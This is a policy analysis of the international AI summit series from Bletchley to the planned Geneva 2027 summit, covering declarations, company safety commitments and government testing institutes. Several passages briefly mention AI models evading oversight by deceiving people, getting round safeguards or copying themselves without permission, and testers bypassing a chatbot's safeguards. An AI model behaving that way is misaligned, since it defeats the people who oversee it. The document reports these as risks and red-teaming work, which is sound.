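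None of the companies promised in this statement to hand over a particular model by a particular date. The UK government's summary, published the same day, went further. It said that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and that the UK welcomed companies' commitments to let its institute test their models. Elsewhere, though, it said only that companies would support "appropriate" independent evaluation. A company that later refused access could cite this weaker wording, even though ministers could quote the stronger passage.

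### Who shaped the texts

| Text | Who was present | Who could shape it | Whose names are on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | All the guests | Governments | 28 countries and the EU |
| Statement on safety testing | A small group of governments, companies and experts | The UK as chair, and probably the governments and companies named | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies |
| Summaries of the discussions | All the guests at various sessions | Anyone could speak, but the UK wrote the summaries | The UK as chair |

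The Declaration was a multilateral text issued at a multi-stakeholder event. The UK government (2023) announced it in a press release on the first day, while talks were still under way. Governments had evidently settled the wording in advance, so professors and campaigners could not have changed it at the roundtables.

Companies had a different position on the second day because the statement on testing described what they would do, so the UK needed at least their consent to name them. Researchers and civil society groups also attended that day's session, but no university, charity or campaign group is named in the statement.

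The guests could exert influence mainly through the discussion. Participants suggested that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Some wanted governments to start testing during training, and several wanted to make voluntary commitments legally binding eventually. The UK recorded these as "more ambitious policies" for future summits. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) also summarised each roundtable, but the UK published those summaries as chair and not as government policy, and nobody was obliged to act on what the guests said.

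### Judgements at the time

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including Amnesty International and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. Cantwell-Corn works for Connected by Data, one of the three groups that coordinated the letter.

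The letter described the summit as a closed-door event that marginalised workers and communities while companies tried to shape the rules for their own systems. It also objected to the focus on remote "existential risks" when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or being unfairly profiled when applying for loans. Amnesty International (2023) similarly said the agenda favoured the technology industry.

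The organisers defended the small size of the meeting. Verdict reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had said the size of the venue limited attendance to 100. The UK government also wanted a small meeting to keep the discussion focused, and pointed to its earlier events as a way for others to contribute.

That is a reasonable argument for a short guest list, but it doesn't explain the choice of guests. The government included 40 industry organisations, and about 150 people attended, 50% more than planned. It could have invited one trade union without losing the benefits of a small meeting. The complaint about civil society in general is less convincing, because the guest list included the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, both of which Cantwell-Corn lists as supporters of the letter, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups concerned with present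 harms.

The critics were largely right about the agenda. Only one of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects such as bias, crime and elections, and the Declaration mentions employment only in a list of areas where AI is already in use. The government could reasonably defend a specialised meeting on the grounds that the OECD and others were working on these harms while no comparable forum dealt with frontier AI. But Sunak's government was reluctant to regulate at home, so people worried about automated sackings could not assume that domestic law would cover what the summit left out.

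Others thought the summit had gone well. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, published by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote that Sunak could justifiably claim some successes. The guests included the American vice president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. Gill also thought Sunak had withstood the possible controversy over China's involvement, which Elon Musk called "essential". The UK government told Parliament that the Declaration's signatories represented most of the world's population and economy.

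Ritchie and colleagues call the Declaration a landmark because all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on global AI risk for the first time. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, wanted binding requirements on companies and called Sunak an "inaction man" for warning of grave risks without legislating. Both judgements can be right, since persuading China and the United States to endorse one text was a diplomatic achievement but will reduce risk only if governments or companies then act.

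### The safety policies companies published

Before the summit, the UK government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collected answers from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The answers came out on 27 October, five days before the summit, together with the government's own list of 42 good practices.

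Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, compared six of the policies with that list, leaving out Inflection's. They gave a policy two points for each practice it met, one for each it possibly met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84.

| Company | Score | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Little about checking its training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published plan for more dangerous models |
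| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished plan for such models |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published that plan |
| Amazon | 58% | No commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Weak on protecting model weights and preventing misuse |

Of the six companies, only Anthropic had already published a safety framework. None invited outsiders to assess its training data or prepared adequately for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six followed the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this as a sign that the government had written that practice too vaguely.

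The percentages need careful reading because a "maybe" earns half marks. Anthropic's 82% is about 69 points out of 84. It could have earned these by clearly meeting 34 practices and possibly meeting one more, or by clearly meeting 27 and possibly meeting the other 15. The review was also rapid and relied on what companies wrote about themselves.

A high score also shows only that a policy matched the government's list, which could itself be too weak. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, found most of the government's requests sensible but noted that they left out independent risk assessments. It judged none of the companies' policies "close to adequate", though it found some much better than others.

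The exercise was still useful and took very little effort. Seven companies answered the same nine questions in public, so researchers could compare them within days. Canada's code, published a month earlier, does not require signatories to answer a common set of questions in public.

### Whether the British institute got access

The promise on testing was harder to keep. According to an April 2024 Politico report, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute their models before release. Only London-based Google DeepMind had given access.

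Ritchie and colleagues quote a more favourable account of the institute's work from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that once Anthropic gave the institute access for testing, the institute was "instantly running large-scale tests". He didn't say whether this happened before release. Companies keep unreleased models secret, so outsiders can't easily check either account.

Access had improved by 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that in April the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Its testers published their findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. They also bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute shares such results with the developers, who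 try to fix the problems. A voluntary arrangement can therefore make models safer when companies cooperate.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit the model for testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the company had not publicly explained why. It also cites a Financial Times claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Politico's 2024 report, if accurate, contradicts that claim.

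Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who told Politico this was "Because they're American companies". The 2023 statement on testing partly supports this position, since each government accepted a role in evaluating models developed in its own country. But the governments also planned to work together and share results, so the statement is a poor justification for leaving Britain out altogether.

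The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. He was more careful about how long this would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

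The institute has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their leading models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote on X that a body that depends on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. A British law that made testing a condition of selling a model in the UK would give the institute a stronger claim to access, although a developer could respond by releasing its model elsewhere first.

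### Did summits replace codes?

Governments worked on voluntary codes and a summit at the same time, often with the same companies. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, a month before the first companies made their commitments to the White House. Canada's code and the G7's code both appeared in the weeks before the summit opened.

Six of the nine areas in Britain's request to companies also overlapped with the White House commitments, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content. The UK added plans for handling more dangerous models, monitoring for misuse and controls on training data. In the Declaration, governments noted the relevance of cooperating on codes of conduct, and summit participants expected the G7's code to set a baseline for leading developers.

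The Seoul summit then produced a code of its own, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies made these commitments in Seoul, and four more had joined by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, written between the Seoul and Paris summits, found them less specific than the White House commitments on subjects such as red-teaming and watermarks. But the Seoul commitments included a promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which the White House commitments lacked. Governments also kept writing codes outside the summits, including the EU's in 2025 and the White House accord in 2026.

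A summit can help a code by giving companies a deadline and an audience. The UK got companies to publish seven safety policies in the week before Bletchley, and many companies published their frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. Summit organizers can also benefit from having a code to announce.

A stronger argument is that the summit took the place of legislation in Britain. A week before it opened, Sunak said that the UK would not "rush to regulate" and asked how a government could write laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not introduced them by July 2025. Britain might have delayed legislation even without a summit, because ministers feared losing investment from American technology companies.

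## How the summits changed: Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

Three more summits followed Bletchley between May 2024 and February 2026, and Switzerland is preparing a fifth for June 2027. The main declaration had 29 endorsers at Bletchley and about 90 in New Delhi, where it no longer contained the word "safety". Governments may have weakened their promises to win wider agreement. Donald Trump's return to the White House in the middle of the series is another possible explanation, because his administration disliked the safety agenda regardless of who else took part.

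### Seoul, May 2024: two subjects join safety

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Beforehand, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak published a joint article that promoted "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. The hosts used "inclusivity" mainly to mean that poorer countries and vulnerable groups should share in the benefits of AI.

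At the Seoul summit, leaders met online on the first day and ministers met on the second. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reports that executives from OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the ministers.

The governments agreed three texts, which appear together in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU endorsed the leaders' Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement on safety science. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and said they wanted to build an international network for AI safety research. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. India endorsed only the ministers' statement.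 China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, endorsed none of the three texts.

The ministers described the dangers more precisely than the leaders or the Bletchley Declaration did. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit.

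That plan would have given governments a counterpart to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised at the same summit to set their own thresholds. An official threshold for help with biological weapons, for example, would have let outsiders see whether a company had set its own too high. But the statement governments issued in Paris nine months later does not mention thresholds.

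Opinions of the Seoul summit depended on which text people looked at. Velasco and Yoshua Bengio both thought well of the companies' promises, though Bengio also wanted regulation. Computer Weekly described the leaders' declaration mainly as a reaffirmation of earlier commitments, which is fair, since the declaration added little to Bletchley apart from the planned network.

### Paris, February 2025: from safety to action

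France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Seoul texts had already used that name in May 2024, so France chose it well before Trump won the American election that November. The summit's stated purpose was to advance the public interest and narrow the gap between countries that have access to AI and those that don't. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: AI that serves the public interest, jobs, trust, international governance, and innovation together with culture.

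Participants came from more than 100 countries. The copy of the final statement on the Prime Minister of Canada's website lists 58 countries, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. More governments joined later, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a total of 61 countries.

The signatories announced a platform to support public-interest AI projects and a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency planned to launch that April. Their statement has much less on safety. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons or loss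 of human control, the dangers that ministers had described in Seoul.

Much of the news from Paris was about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen announced a European initiative to mobilise €200 billion. Most of this was money that private investors had pledged or that the leaders hoped to attract from them. The meeting's purpose had moved a long way since Bletchley, where investment was not among the British government's five objectives.

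### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government wanted more about risk, and said that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go "far enough" on national security (quoted in Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, *For People, Planet, and Progress*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance gave the American objection in a speech, in which he urged governments to discuss opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes his phrase "hand-wringing about safety".

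Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and said the pace of the technology required more focus and urgency. Campaigners had used the same phrase about the 2023 Bletchley summit, but because they thought its agenda was too narrow and left out workers. The Paris agenda included work, energy and market concentration, which addressed much of the campaigners' complaint but also led to Amodei's criticism.

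António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the best case for the wider agenda in a speech published by the United Nations. He said a few companies and countries were racing ahead while most developing nations were "left out in the cold", and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". A government whose hospitals and schools cannot afford AI has little reason to attend a meeting about models that only a few American and Chinese companies can build.

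Both complaints can be correct. In Paris the governments added subjects and dropped the detail on safety, but they could have added the subjects and kept the detail. The ministers in Seoul had covered energy use, workers' skills and developing countries in the same document as biological weapons.

### New Delhi, February 2026: from action to impact

India held the AI Impact Summit over five days in February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). The Indian government wanted to discuss how people could use AI in farming, health care, education and public services rather than who was building the most capable models. It organised the programme around the themes of people, planet and progress, with seven working groups.

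Singh and colleagues report that about 600,000 people attended the New Delhi summit, including delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government and over 300 exhibitors. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, so one figure may count visits and the other people. Even the lower figure is 2,000 times the attendance at Bletchley. According to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, the United States and China did not send their heads of state, and the meeting fell during the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday.

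An Indian official told Brookings researchers and others that opening the summit to the public was meant to democratise it. Thousands of young engineers were able to hear leading figures in AI, but they had no part in the decisions, since only governments and international organisations endorsed the declaration.

The summit also attracted announcements of more than $200 billion in investment. Singh and colleagues report that the Indian companies Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion over seven years and $100 billion by 2035, respectively. Those two pledges alone total $210 billion, but the companies may not spend the money, and most of the spending would come years after the summit.

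### A declaration that almost everyone could endorse

The number of endorsers rose for several weeks. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported a total of 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Brookings counted 92 in March. The endorsers included China, Russia and all the G7 countries, two of which had refused to endorse the Paris statement.

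The full text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, shows why so many could agree to it. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the endorsers mostly "take note of" the summit's products, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without approving it. These products include the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have worked, and a charter on wider access to AI, which only 25 countries and organisations endorsed separately.

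The collection could help governments judge whether to copy a project. Its entry on Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courts that African courts are now piloting, records what the project cost and what staff it needed. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, who describe the entry in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, want the collection to include failures too. They work for Carnegie India, a think tank that helped create the collection.

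The United States endorsed the declaration, but Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office and head of the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that policy focused on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He approved of the summits' shift in focus from safety to action to impact, but doubted whether the new names were "much more than cosmetic".

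Brookings suggests that the American endorsement may show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. A simpler explanation is that the declaration asked for nothing that Washington opposed. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain. It refused to sign the Paris text, saying that the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security, and both objections apply at least as well to the New Delhi text. Either Britain's position had changed or those objections were not its only reasons for refusing.

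The wording also suggests that it was chosen with American objections in mind. Kratsios criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and the declaration contains none of the words "safety", "climate", "equity" or "inclusive". India had working groups on "Safe and Trusted AI" and on inclusion, but the matching parts of the declaration are headed "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". Proving who asked for the changes would require the earlier drafts. Brookings points out that the American government's own 2025 guidance told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", so the government did not object to the word "safe" in every context.

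### How observers judged New Delhi

Nidhi Singh, in the introductory essays of *For People, Planet, and Progress*, considers the declaration a success for India because it showed that a developing country could set the terms of a global discussion on technology and win broad agreement to them. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, welcomes the attention to data on how people use AI.

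Amnesty International disagreed, calling the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, and saying that AI in India was contributing to mass surveillance. The New Delhi declaration supports its complaint, because it does not contain the phrase "human rights", which appears several times in the Paris statement. Brookings called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" but noted that specialists did discuss safety there. Bengio presented the latest international report on AI safety, and several panels discussed how hard it is to test models that now pass most existing tests.

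These judgements differ because people wanted different things from the meeting. The New Delhi summit did better than any earlier summit at getting developing countries a hearing and showing them working projects, but it did almost nothing to get governments to restrain dangerous AI.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

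In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test their systems in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* presents both promises as aids to policymaking. Companies remain free to choose their own tools and methods.

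| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the start | 16 | 13 |
| What they publish | A safety framework | Figures on how people use their systems |
| What they test for | Severe risks, against thresholds | Performance across languages and cultures |
| What they do if a model is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | Not covered |

The New Delhi promises add to the Seoul ones, so a company that signed both has more obligations than before. But companies could have renewed or tightened their safety promises at the summit, and they did neither. The same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Companies also lose little by keeping the New Delhi promises, since they already collect usage data and a model that works better in Hindi or Swahili will attract more customers.

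The promise on languages is still worth having. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of work by researchers and campaigners. They say many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of tests. Translating English tests does not solve the problem, because health questions written for Americans may hardly mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. A model could therefore score well in an Indian language and still give bad advice to patients there.

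Better testing in other languages can also improve safety in the sense used at Bletchley, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with the same request in another language. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, interprets the commitment as extending safety tests to other languages, but also says that safety was not a core theme of the summit.

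Bhatia and colleagues fear that companies will comply with the commitment only superficially. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly, involve local experts in designing the tests, and let independent researchers run their own. The commitment requires none of this, so a developer could translate an existing test into one more language, run it once and say it had complied.

### Geneva, June 2027: what Switzerland has planned

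The fifth summit will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement of 12 August, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. A host's official aims therefore include the word "safe" again, alongside economic goals. The Council's first plans, set out in June 2025, also sought to highlight international law and fundamental rights, which the August announcement does not mention.

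The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti to steer the preparations. She led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. The department for environment, transport, energy and communications is in charge and works with the foreign and economic departments. Tejas Bharadwaj, another contributor to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, had suggested that Switzerland start talks on an institution like CERN that would independently audit AI models for the whole world. Gianotti would be an obvious person to lead such talks, but the government has not made the idea one of its stated aims.

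The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. In June 2025 the government expected to pay for it from its existing budget and from sponsors, and in January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council announced in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it had secured the funding. It has promised that sponsors will have no influence on the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. Outsiders can judge that promise better once they know who the sponsors are, since companies that sell AI have the strongest motive to pay.

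Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports a speech that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is in charge, gave in July 2026 at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, also in Geneva. Switzerland has begun to put this multi-stakeholder process into practice with a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can all take part in the consultations.

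Two of the Swiss officials responsible had already helped run a smaller consultation. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes a roundtable and an online call that brought in 55 submissions, 52 with substantive answers. The resulting report, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), concludes that inclusivity "must be designed as a process, not treated as an event feature". Its respondents wanted groups working in several languages and regions before the summit opened. Consulting this early is an improvement on Bletchley, where some of the consultation came too late to change the agenda.

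Civil society groups have more specific requests. At meetings described in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, participants from Latin America wanted companies to routinely check how their products affect human rights. Participants from Asia asked whether anyone would track progress on the promises of earlier summits. Such tracking would take few resources and would suit a host with few powers. The Swiss could ask every company that signed in Seoul or New Delhi to report what it had done, then publish the answers and name the companies that did not reply.

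The Swiss announcements specify who may attend the Geneva summit and who may comment, but not who will draft or sign the final text. If governments consult everyone but write the text alone, the summit will be multilateral, which is respectable but less than "genuinely multi-stakeholder" suggests.

### Does a broader summit make weaker promises?

Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in the main text of each summit.

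| Summit | Endorsers of the main text | References to safety | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | China, India, Brazil |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | 0 | None of the leading AI powers |

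Counting words is a crude measure, since the six references to safety in the Paris statement include two uses of "safe" and one mention of the Bletchley summit by its official name. But the content of the statements changed in the same direction as the counts. Ministers in Seoul described particular dangers and planned thresholds for them, while governments in New Delhi did neither.

This pattern makes sense because a declaration normally needs the consent of every government that signs it, and each additional government could object to a sentence. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a particular promise on safety, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is about 60% with ten governments, 24% with 28, 5% with 58 and 1% with 90. If any government objects, the host has to leave out either the promise or the governments that object to it.

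Real governments do not decide independently, and the record does not fit the theory very well. In Seoul, 27 countries backed the ministers' statement and ten backed the leaders', yet the ministers were more exact about severe risks. The larger group, which added Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, did leave out the phrase "democratic values", which the leaders had promised to promote. The ministers seem to have avoided wording that divided the additional members, but safety was not a divisive subject among them in 2024.

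New members cannot explain the whole change either. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm, and the New Delhi text, which did not. The companies' promises also became weaker on safety, even though fewer companies signed in New Delhi than in Seoul.

Politics had changed in the meantime. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. In November, the European Commission proposed delaying part of its AI Act. Pressure from Kenya or Bangladesh does not explain these changes.

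American politics doesn't fully explain the change either, because France had renamed its summit before Trump's election. Each host also had its own priorities. Britain started the series because of frontier risks and still co-hosted the Seoul summit. France wanted investment and a European alternative to American technology, while India wanted AI that its own population could use. Adding subjects takes time and attention away from safety, but the ministers' statement in Seoul added them and still included a detailed passage on severe risks.

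A weak declaration may also attract more signatures, because it gives governments less to object to. The United States rejected the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi declaration, which asked for less and had more endorsers. If weakness does attract signatures, the New Delhi declaration got about 90 endorsements partly because it was weak, and that number is not evidence that broad participation weakened it.

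The four summits do not provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations, because the hosts, guests, topics and American government all changed within a little over two years. They do rule out the simplest version of the trade-off, in which every additional participant weakens the promises on safety, but they do not show that broader participation never weakens them. Successive drafts of the New Delhi declaration would be much better evidence, because they would show which governments asked for which changes.

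A host can publish more than one text, so that some participants can agree to something more exact without excluding the rest from the summit. At Bletchley, the UK paired the general declaration with a statement on testing from a smaller group of governments and companies. India did something similar with its charter on access to AI. However, the countries that most need to accept a safety promise may stay out of the smaller group.

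Geneva will provide a fifth case, but only one outcome would help decide between the two explanations. If a broad group of governments agrees to precise safety commitments there, breadth cannot have been the main obstacle. If they agree to another vague text, the cause could be either the breadth of the group or the Trump administration, which will still be in office. However, the administration's views have shifted. Trump signed the White House accord on controls and audits seven months after Kratsios criticised safety-focused policy in New Delhi.

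## What the summits left behind and how to judge them

People who call a summit a success may mean any of four things:

1. Governments or companies signed a text.
2. Somebody created an institution.
3. A company or government acted differently.
4. The risk from AI fell.

Commentators often don't distinguish between what the summits produced and whether they made AI less dangerous. In January 2025 Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, credited the series with "remarkable progress" and listed the companies' safety commitments, an international scientific report and a declaration. These two signed texts and one publication may have made AI less dangerous, but their existence doesn't show that they did.

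### From signatures to lower risk

Anyone can read the list of signatories. An institution is also easy to see, since it has staff and a website, but an observer still has to find out whether it does anything useful. To show that a company changed its behaviour, a researcher needs to know what it did before, what it did afterwards and what else could have caused the change. Companies keep much of this information private.

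A fall in risk is the hardest to show because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year, and a summit halves it to 1%. That would be a major achievement, but the chance of five years without a catastrophe would only rise from 90% to 95%, so five such years would be almost no evidence that the summit had worked. Researchers can instead measure things like how long testers need to get round a model's safeguards, and hope that these are connected to the danger.

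For the last three meanings, the right comparison is with what would have happened without the summit. Comparing before and after makes the summits look better than they were, because governments and companies were already reacting to ChatGPT. Ten of the companies that signed in Seoul had published a safety framework by March 2025, but three of them had written theirs before or around the time they signed. The summit therefore prompted at most seven frameworks, and some of those might have been written anyway because EU rules were on the way. A summit can also have made things worse, if it took the place of something better, such as a law.

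Participants sometimes describe effects that outsiders can't see. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the University of Oxford, write that the summits "empowered internal safety teams at AI companies". This is plausible, because an employee who wants more testing can point to a public promise with a date on it. But when they describe the summits' successes, they don't name any decision that such a team won. Two of the 30 authors work at Google DeepMind, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo. These people were well placed to know about such effects, but they also had reasons to think well of the series.

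### The national safety institutes

The summits' most visible legacy is AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Britain and the United States both announced one around the time of the Bletchley summit.

Britain would probably have had an AI safety institute without the summit. The government set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, two months before Rishi Sunak announced the summit, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Sunak had also said in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. The summit added a public statement on testing that named ten companies, which made it more embarrassing for them to refuse testing. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write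 guidelines on testing AI. The American institute became part of NIST.

The institutes that followed can more plausibly be credited to the summits. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own over roughly the next year. Most of these countries had little frontier development to supervise, so without the British example and an international group to join, they would have been less likely to all choose the same kind of body so quickly.

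Both original institutes have since changed their names and their work. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. The administration has since replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence".

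The new names matter less for some risks than for others. A test of whether a model can help with a cyber attack is the same whether officials file it under safety or security, but work on bias had no obvious place under the new British remit. Both bodies survived, which is worth something, since the American one outlasted the president who created it. The British institute also provides some of the best evidence that a summit-era institution changes what companies do, because it finds ways round their safeguards and the companies then try to close them.

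### What the institutes do together

In November 2024, the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had called for in Seoul. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The United States led the network only briefly. Goo (2025), in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, reports that members chose the head of the British institute in July 2025 to replace Elizabeth Kelly, the former director of the American institute. That December, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

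Members of the network have tested models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

The other main activity is agreeing how to test. Small choices in method can change a result so much that a minister reading two reports on the same model might think they described different ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that gives it one attempt will usually record a failure. An institute that gives it ten attempts and counts any success has a 65% chance of recording a pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

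In February 2026 the members published a list of shared positions, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives the details. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, estimate the uncertainty, check transcripts for errors and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. They had not settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, since a detailed report could help someone reproduce them. They also hadn't settled how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and software, instead of only the model.

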